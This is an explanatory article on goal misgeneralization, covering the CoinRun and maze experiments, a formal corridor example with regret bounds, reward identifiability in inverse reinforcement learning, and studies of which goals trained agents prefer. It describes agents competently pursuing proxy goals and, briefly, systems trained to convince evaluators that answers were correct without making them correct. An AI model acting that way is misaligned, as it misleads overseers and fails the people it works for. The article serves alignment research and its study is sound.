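# Training and generalization when every training environment fits several goals

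## Goals, training environments and what training can leave open

A machine learning system learns from a limited set of situations and then has to act in others. Sometimes two different goals call for the same behavior in every training situation. Even if the developer rewarded exactly the right behavior and the system earned the maximum reward, those rewards don't determine which goal the system will pursue when the two call for different behavior. If it pursues the wrong one, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. They first studied it mostly in reinforcement learning and more recently in language models.

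Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's task as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers. Researchers commonly discount later rewards, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and a coin that gives a reward of 10, an agent that reaches the coin at step 10 has a return of about 9, and one that reaches it at step 50 has a return of about 6. A policy's regret is the best possible policy's return minus its own, so if no policy reaches the coin before step 10, the slower agent's regret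 is about 3.

Developers rarely train an agent in a single situation. For a maze task, for example, a program may generate thousands of layouts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each such situation a level. The training distribution gives the probability of each level appearing in training. Deployment usually brings a distribution shift, meaning that these probabilities change and levels may appear that were never in training.

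Many policies can earn the same return on the training levels but behave differently elsewhere, just as many curves can pass through the same few points. Which policy training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights, and partly on inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method more likely to reach one solution than another that fits the training data equally well, such as the design of the network or a tendency to learn simple visual features before complicated ones.

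### Get the coin, or go right

A developer might want to train an agent to get the coin in a video game where the character starts at the left and jumps over pits and enemies to reach it. The reward function matches this goal, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But in every training level, the coin is at the far right end.

"Get the coin" is the intended goal (or true goal), the reward function the designer wants the system to pursue everywhere. "Go right" is a proxy goal, a different reward function that rewards the same behavior in most or all of training, but not everywhere. During training, an agent pursuing either goal runs the same course, touches the coin and collects 10 points.

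If the coin is moved to a platform near the start, getting it takes a short hop, while reaching the end of the level takes a long run away from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built this game from an existing benchmark called CoinRun. Their agent generally ignored the displaced coin and ran to the end of the level.

The level with the coin near the start is a distinguishing level, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Moving the coin does not always make a level distinguishing. For example, if the coin fills a corridor that the agent must run through to go right, and play continues after the pickup, the agent still gets the coin by going right.

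### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The two 2022 papers that established the term define it in different ways.

Langosco and colleagues start from an agent that a developer has trained to maximize a reward function R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent, in a changed environment, earns little of R because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize some other reward function R′. The difficult word is "capably", since a policy that merely flails about also earns little. Their formal test therefore compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened when the policy ran. One explanation treats the policy as goal-directed:

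P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R)

The sum runs over candidate reward functions R, each with a prior weight η(R). The rival explanation treats the policy as a device, a rule d with no goal behind it:

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d)

The policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and the agent explanation gives its trajectories, on average, the higher probability.

Langosco and colleagues tried this test in a small grid world in which any open square could be the goal. A policy that walked to the goal's former location was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started from another square, was rated at 0.07. These results match intuition, but the test is of little use for diagnosing a large system because useful priors over goals are hard to write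 down and the calculations quickly become intractable.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learning system, with or without rewards. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

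The earlier definition doesn't require the model to be capable of the intended task, and adding this requirement can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin sits on a ledge above any jump the agent has learned, and the agent runs past it to the right. This is goal misgeneralization by the agent-and-device test, but a lack of skill by the definition of Shah and colleagues, unless the agent could learn the higher jump quickly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition with a stricter competence requirement. The agent must be optimal for the training objective throughout training, and then, in the new situations, be optimal for some other goal and do very badly by the training objective. Few real networks are exactly optimal at anything, but the idealization is convenient for proofs.

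A wrong reward function produces a different failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Those systems did well on their reward, but it was a poor proxy for what the developers wanted. An agent that runs past the coin, by contrast, does badly on the reward function that trained it. Someone who kept measuring the training reward in deployment would see the coin agent's score fall sharply, while the score of a system trained on a faulty reward would look fine.

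An agent can also fail in a new environment by losing its skill. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give the example of altering the image contrast in CoinRun, which corrupts what the agent sees. Shah and colleagues flipped another agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that has lost its skill can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm, because it can bring about states that a clumsy agent would never reach. This is the main reason safety researchers single out goal misgeneralization from the many ways in which learning systems fail on unfamiliar inputs.

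### Rare evidence and no evidence

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when training contains evidence against the wrong goal. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had sometimes earned points from apples and never from shields. A policy of always favoring shields had still done well enough on the short episodes.

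Full ambiguity is the stricter case in which the training distribution gives distinguishing levels zero probability. Suppose instead that one training level in a thousand has the coin near the start, and that on those levels the best policy would have a return of 9 while an agent that always goes right gets nothing. Averaged over training, that agent's regret is 0.009. A learning algorithm can easily fail to correct such a small shortfall, but a developer who finds these levels can train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly study this case, in which distinguishing levels are rare but present. Under full ambiguity, the average regret of the best go-right policy is exactly zero, so searching through the training levels would not reveal a mistake to correct.

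Friedl and colleagues define a similar condition, goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Full ambiguity is a slightly weaker condition, since the intended goal may also have optimal policies that are not optimal for the proxy goal.

Sometimes the fix is obvious. A level with the coin near the start is reachable, meaning that the developer could build it and score it correctly before deployment, and the game is ambiguous only because nobody moved the coin. In other cases the developer could build the missing level but is unlikely to think of it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she tended to meet friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where she prefers" led to the same bookings. A training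 example set in a pandemic would have distinguished them, but training data always has many features that never vary, and nobody can list them all in advance.

There are also levels that the developer can build but cannot score. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which all happen to be right. Friedl and colleagues point out that the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" agree throughout training. They disagree on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to detect, and the engineer cannot label that code reliably.

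### Where the idea came from

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem to at least 2016. They trace to the same time an analogy still in use, in which evolution selected humans for the number of their descendants, but humans ended up caring about food and love. In 2018 Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system handles a novel situation incompetently, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite that distinction as a forerunner of the present concept, while Langosco and colleagues say two works from 2019 may have been the first to make the distinction explicitly. An early version of their own paper used the term "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the two 2022 papers brought that name into wider use. One gave the first demonstrations in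 trained agents, and the other gave examples that included one with a language model and no reinforcement learning.

### Conversations that fit several values

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer would like. This stage may have no explicit reward function, but the same analysis applies. A prompt corresponds to a level, the example conversations correspond to the training distribution, and the candidate goals are values or motives that would explain the assistant's replies.

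*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example in which conversations express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The replies fit a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or opinions about cheese with no wider value behind them. The cheese conversations don't show which of these is intended, though a question about art or transportation can bring out the difference. A developer who had affordability in mind has given only correct examples, just as the developer of the coin game gave only correct rewards.

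Training data that rarely distinguishes between two goals can also have a different effect from data that never does. In an experiment from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of five ships and a trade route and decides which ship to send. It could be following a charter of rules or maximizing profit. In one fine-tuning set, both motives lead to the same ship in all 8,192 examples. In another, they lead to different ships in 164 examples (2%), and the sample answer is consistent with only one motive. Those few examples were enough to outweigh a motive that the researchers had instilled beforehand with far more text.

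Outside such constructed cases, it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning consisted mainly of innocuous questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless that does harm" lead to the same answer. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the tips. In that case the feedback was wrong, and this is not an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

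Language models have a longer training history than the coin agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that the most advanced systems are trained in several stages, starting with text prediction, then fine-tuning, then one or more rounds of reinforcement learning, and that developers intend some of these stages to shape the values the system acts on. What a network learns in one stage becomes part of its inductive bias in the next. Two models with different earlier training can therefore go through identical fine-tuning on cheese and still give different recommendations about art.

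## Why reward cannot decide between goals that always agree

As long as every coin lies at the far right, an agent that goes right and an agent that seeks the coin collect the same rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized cases like this one to prove what a training objective permits when levels that distinguish the goals are rare. Their definitions also cover training with no such levels.

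### Two goals in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A coin lies in one of the other cells, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or cell 5. The intended goal, R, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin. The proxy goal, R′, gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on the agent's first move counts in full and a reward on its second move counts as 0.9.

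In the formal setting, all levels share the same states and actions, but each level has its own starting state and its own rules for what each action does. The corridor's levels differ only in where the coin lies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define levels without a reward function, so they can compare two goals on the same levels. They also let the policy see the level, so it can act differently for each position of the coin. Below, "regret" always means regret under the intended goal.

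When the coin is in cell 5, going right reaches it on the second move, and the return is 0.9 under both goals. When the coin is in cell 2, the best policy for the intended goal moves one step left, for a return of 1. A policy that goes right ends the episode in cell 5 without the coin, so its regret is 1.

| Coin in cell | Best return under the intended goal | Return from always going right | Regret | Type of level |
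|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | distinguishing |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | distinguishing |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | distinguishing |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | non-distinguishing |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also grade distinguishing levels by how much regret pursuing the proxy goal can produce. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has regret greater than C. The level with the coin in cell 2 is C-distinguishing for any C below 1. When C is 0, every level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal in them can produce some regret but never more than C.

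The level with the coin in cell 4 is a distinguishing level even though going right collects the coin. Collecting the coin ends the episode, so no policy can reach cell 5. Every policy has a proxy return of 0, so all are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that walks left and never gets the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because training on them penalizes some policy that is best for the proxy goal, but not necessarily the one the agent has learned. If a developer added only levels with the coin in cell 4, training would include distinguishing levels but still wouldn't penalize always going right.

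The definitions depend only on whether the best policies for the proxy goal are also best for the intended goal, not on whether the reverse holds. Suppose the rules change so that play continues after the agent takes the coin, which lies in cell 4. An agent that runs right to cell 5 picks up the coin on the way, which is ideal for both goals. An agent that takes the coin and then stops does equally well on the intended goal but badly on the proxy goal. The level still counts as non-distinguishing because the developer trains with the intended reward, and every policy that is best for the proxy goal also earns the maximum intended reward.

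### When pursuing the proxy is good enough

Real training rarely finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it as finding some policy whose average training return is within ε of the best possible, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

When α is no larger than ε, their Theorem 1 guarantees that some policy is within ε of the best return in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best possible deployment return under the intended goal.

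The proof builds this policy by combining one policy per level, which works because a policy's actions can depend on the level. For each distinguishing level, it uses a policy that is best for the proxy goal and has a regret above C. For every other level, it uses any policy that is best for the proxy goal. The combined policy has zero regret on non-distinguishing levels, by definition. On distinguishing levels, its regret is at most 1, because the least it can earn is 0 and the most any policy can earn is 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so its average training regret is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment they make up a share β, so its average regret is above βC.

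When α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, this policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. In the corridor, if the coin is in cell 2 with probability α and otherwise in cell 5, always going right has an average training regret of α, which equals the training bound.

The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. A policy that seeks the coin also passes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modeling inductive bias. Raising α just above ε doesn't guarantee safety. A policy that loses slightly more than C on every distinguishing level has a training regret slightly above αC, so training is certain to rule it out only if ε is no larger than αC. If C is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, at least 2% of training levels must be distinguishing, rather than 1%.

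While α is above zero, a developer can improve training by optimizing more thoroughly, which lowers ε, or by using the distinguishing levels more often, which raises α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training on the levels with the highest regret would exclude these policies, if done well enough.

### Perfect training and unlimited data

When α is zero, the condition in Theorem 1 holds even if ε is zero. Every training level then has the coin in cell 5, so always going right is exactly optimal in the corridor. Even an algorithm that searched through every policy might correctly return this one. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that when the cheese in a maze is always in the top-left corner, any strategy that takes a shortest path to that corner has zero regret.

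The training reward leaves open more than which of the two goals the agent learns. It does not constrain what the agent does when the coin is in cell 2. An agent can score perfectly in training and still pace back and forth in that case, pursuing no goal. Anyone who predicts that the agent will pursue a coherent goal outside training is therefore assuming something about how learning generalizes.

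Even with only two goals to choose between, more episodes don't help. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the reward is for the coin and a 40% chance that it is for reaching cell 5. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply these odds, 1.5 to 1, by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed rewards under the two goals. With the coin in cell 5, every move earns the same reward under both goals, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 no matter how many episodes the observer sees.

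A single episode with the coin in cell 2, however, can distinguish the two goals. If the agent steps left, an accurate reward would be 1 under the coin goal and 0 under the cell-5 goal. Even if the reward signal were wrong 10% of the time, seeing a 1 would multiply the odds of the coin goal by 9 and raise its probability from 60% to 93%.

A neural network is not an observer weighing two hypotheses, but a similar calculation exists for networks. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every setting w of the network's parameters:

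p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n·Gₙ(w)) · φ(w)

Here φ(w) is the prior, n is the number of trajectories in the data and Gₙ(w) is the policy's regret estimated from them. If two settings have equal regret, the exponential factor is the same for both. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same as in the prior, however large n is.

This needs a qualification, because many settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same behavior, and what matters is the total probability of each such group. Elliott and colleagues prove that this total depends on regret and on a measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ. Roughly speaking, λ is small when many of the settings close to a solution perform almost as well as the solution itself. For a solution with regret G, the negative logarithm of the group's probability is, apart from smaller terms and a constant common to all groups,

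n·G + λ·log n

When two solutions have equal regret, only the first term cancels. If λ is lower by 1 for one solution than for the other, ten times as much data multiplies the odds in its favor by about ten. More training can therefore make one of two goals that always agree more likely, but it favors the goal with the simpler solution, even if that is not the intended goal. If going to a corner is simpler to implement than finding the cheese, extra training makes the proxy goal more likely. This result applies to an idealized learner, and experiments are needed to determine which goals real networks prefer.

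### The same ambiguity in inferring rewards

Researchers met this kind of ambiguity earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to produce behavior instead, but in both, several reward functions can fit everything that happens in a limited set of situations. Langosco and colleagues drew this connection in their paper on goal misgeneralization.

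Ng and Russell called the problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They also described that set exactly. If R is a list of rewards, one for each state, a policy π is optimal when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The matrix P_a gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π gives the corresponding probabilities under the policy's actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality therefore means that the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy. Typically, a whole region of reward functions satisfies this inequality. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action then has the same return.

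Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in their unit and zero point. No experiment can tell them apart, but this is harmless because they lead to the same choices in every environment. Other reward functions lead to the same choices in one environment but different choices in another. In one example, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter could discover that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

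If the experimenter can create any environment on a given set of states, very few experiments are enough to identify the agent's reward function. Amin and Singh's method first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair, which reveals the one it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best state quickly, and another finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter learns how valuable the state is by adjusting the odds of the gamble, halving the range of uncertainty each time. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, about 27 environments are enough. The method recovers any reward function up to its unit and zero point, unless the reward is the same everywhere.

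Few experimenters have such freedom. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one cell is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some cell by more than 5 on average. Adding mazes reduces the ambiguity, but this experimenter can learn at most what the agent would do in every maze that walls can make.

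The data in these experiments are choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that rewards leave a similar gap, although they contain more information than choices do. Even a learner that sees every trajectory that can occur in an environment, along with its exact return, cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward function. One adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state and is zero at the start and end of an episode. These additions cancel over a whole episode and never change which policies are best. The other kind is more serious because it gives arbitrary rewards to transitions that cannot occur in that environment.

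The two goals in the corridor differ in this second way. R and R′ assign different rewards only when the agent steps onto a coin in cell 2 or arrives in cell 5 without finding a coin, and neither can happen if the coin is always in cell 5. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, so an agent that stays in training corridors can use either goal. But they conclude that if the states in deployment are very different from those in training, what a system has learned about reward there depends mostly on its inductive bias.

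They also prove that the states don't need to be so different. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a learner knows only that the average reward is 1. The rewards for A and B could be 1 and 1, or 100 and −98. If the action always leads to A in deployment, its reward could therefore be 1 or 100. A learner that saw the return of each trajectory could rule out the wrong possibility, but one that saw only an expert's choices, or a table of the expected return of each action, could not.

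Feedback from a second environment can rule out rewards that fit all the feedback from the first. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, when a person gives feedback such as which of two trajectories is better. In the corridor, the features could be "reached the coin" and "reached cell 5", with weights of (1, 0) for the intended goal and (0, 1) for the proxy. While the coin stays in cell 5, every trajectory has both features or neither, so feedback cannot show how to divide the weight between them. According to the paper's theorem, whenever another environment allows a comparison that is not a combination of those available in the first, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both.

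One comparison in a new environment may not rule out every alternative goal. With the coin in cell 2, a person's preference for going left over going right rules out the weights (0, 1). Weights of (0.5, 0.5) are still possible, because they also favor the coin, which is closer. To rule them out, the person must also prefer a detour that reaches the coin on the third move over a direct run to cell 5.

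Larian and colleagues tested an algorithm that picks environments for the new constraints they add, then questions to ask within them. In two grid-based domains, it used feedback from an average of 4 to 12 environments to teach reward functions that led to zero or almost zero regret on layouts it had not used. Spreading the same number of questions at random left more regret. But the algorithm had access to the true reward, and the new layouts were the same kind as the old ones, so the experiment tested how well it chose among environments that a teacher can build.

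### Never sampled or out of reach

Suppose two developers each train an agent in corridors where the coin is always in cell 5. The first has a program that can place the coin anywhere, but left a setting at its default. The second has a simulator that can only place coins in cell 5, although the agent will later work in corridors with coins elsewhere. The developers face different problems, but their agents see the same levels and earn the same rewards, and the odds between the two goals remain 1.5 to 1 for both. Nobody could tell from the training records which developer had trained which agent.

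The developer with the flexible program can generate distinguishing levels, but the current training distribution includes none (α = 0), so the developer can replace that distribution. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. If nobody notices that such levels are missing, an automatic search for levels with high regret can help, provided it can produce distinguishing levels.

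Reward can also fail to separate the goals by chance. If one level in a thousand distinguishes them, a run of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such level. A longer run would probably include some, so this is not full ambiguity.

The developer with the rigid simulator can use only non-distinguishing levels, so α is zero however the levels are mixed or ordered. Theorem 1 therefore applies with ε = 0 to every training distribution, and a search for high-regret levels cannot find any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a developer can train on distinguishing levels once someone has identified them, and write that other assumptions may be necessary if all the levels accessible before deployment are non-distinguishing.

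They also assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. This excludes levels that a developer can build but not score, such as code with flaws too subtle for the engineer who labels it to notice. Better tools could let developers score answers that they could not check before. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

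## Which goal agents learn from ambiguous training

When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the trained network still behaves in some particular way in levels where the goals require different actions. To find out how, researchers train agents on the ambiguous levels and then observe them in levels that distinguish the goals. Experiments in 2022 mostly established that competent agents can end up with a proxy goal. Later studies trained hundreds of agents, changing one factor at a time, to find out why a network learns one goal rather than another.

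### Corners, walls and keys

Langosco and colleagues built most of their tests from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Their agents saw only the screen's pixels and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The levels vary too much for an agent to succeed by memorizing a few routes, so it has to learn skills that carry over to new levels.

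In the coin game, the agents generally ran past a displaced coin, but they didn't ignore it entirely. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The real agents missed it less often.

In training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

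The same training taught two parts of the network different things. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to correct the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could walk through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, although the actor had learned to go right, so a developer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

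In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to that corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, which gave the agent some evidence that reaching the corner was not the goal. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

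In their third game, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, so the agent could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar color. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted the agent to learn from being rewarded for reaching yellow lines.

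The fourth game has keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that displayed its inventory. In training, the proxy (collecting keys) was closely but not perfectly linked to the intended goal (opening chests). Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it opens chests.

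### Following a guide and asking questions

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed anyway and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could have noticed the mistake because its observations included its past rewards, which kept getting more negative, but following the partner had never been a bad idea in training.

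The other example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as *j + o − 6*, after asking the user for their values. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given *6 + 2*, however, it responded with "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten samples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

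These examples show that goal misgeneralization happens, but give little evidence of how often. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display it, although they came across the agent with the partner by chance. They also note that the concept alone isn't enough to predict which goal training will produce. That requires some knowledge of the learner's inductive bias.

### What agents value after one or two stages of training

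Brown and Young set out to measure that bias and predict its effects. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns -0.1. When the red cross is the only object in the maze, the reward fits the goals "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" equally well.

The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goal objects, which combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a "distractor", an extra object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

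For the tests, Brown and Young added a new color and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, with the difference between two scores predicting how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even among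 objects they had never seen in training. This figure measures only consistency, since the scores come from each agent's own choices and not from its training history.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than color. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which is also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. But shape did not always matter more. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds.

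Earlier training affected what the two-stage agents learned later. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still valued blue things and diamonds, although they had been useless to it in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with learning in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because going to red things already worked, so the agent gained little by learning to value crosses. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

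### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young's model of this process, called latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers instead of its network's 4.8 million parameters. It describes each object by a list φ with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The ten numbers, w, change during training. A table of numbers S, the same for all agents, determines how easily the agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The value of an object to the agent is

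v = φ · Sw

and the predicted probability that the agent goes to an object when it is alone in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). For a choice between two objects, the model compares eᵛ for each of them with 1 for reaching neither.

The model doesn't train a network. It simulates training by repeatedly changing w in whichever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. A constant τ stops this process before the probability reaches 1, since real agents are imperfect. Without a distractor, the simulation settles when the goal has a value of 1/τ. Every change to w along the way is a multiple of Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged, so the end point follows from the starting point:

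w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Geometrically, training projects w onto the nearest setting that gives the goal a value of 1/τ. The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of 1/τ. If earlier training has already made the agent value the goal highly, the numerator is small and the agent learns little.

A simplified case shows how the formula produces the effects of earlier training. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, 1/τ is 1, and the agent starts out valuing nothing. Training on a red cross then adds 0.5 to the value of red and 0.5 to the value of crosses. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, red already has a value of 0.5 when training on the red cross begins. The value of a red cross is then only 0.5 short of 1, so red and cross gain 0.25 each.

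| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value, red grows stronger and the cross gains only half as much as it would have without the first stage. If the two goals share no feature, the formula gives the same result in either order.

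In reality, some features are easier to learn than others, and S represents this difference. With the numbers Brown and Young fitted to their agents, and again starting from zero, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross and one third to red. Training on a red diamond gives about 56% to red and 44% to the diamond. Both results match the direction of the preferences the researchers observed in those two agents.

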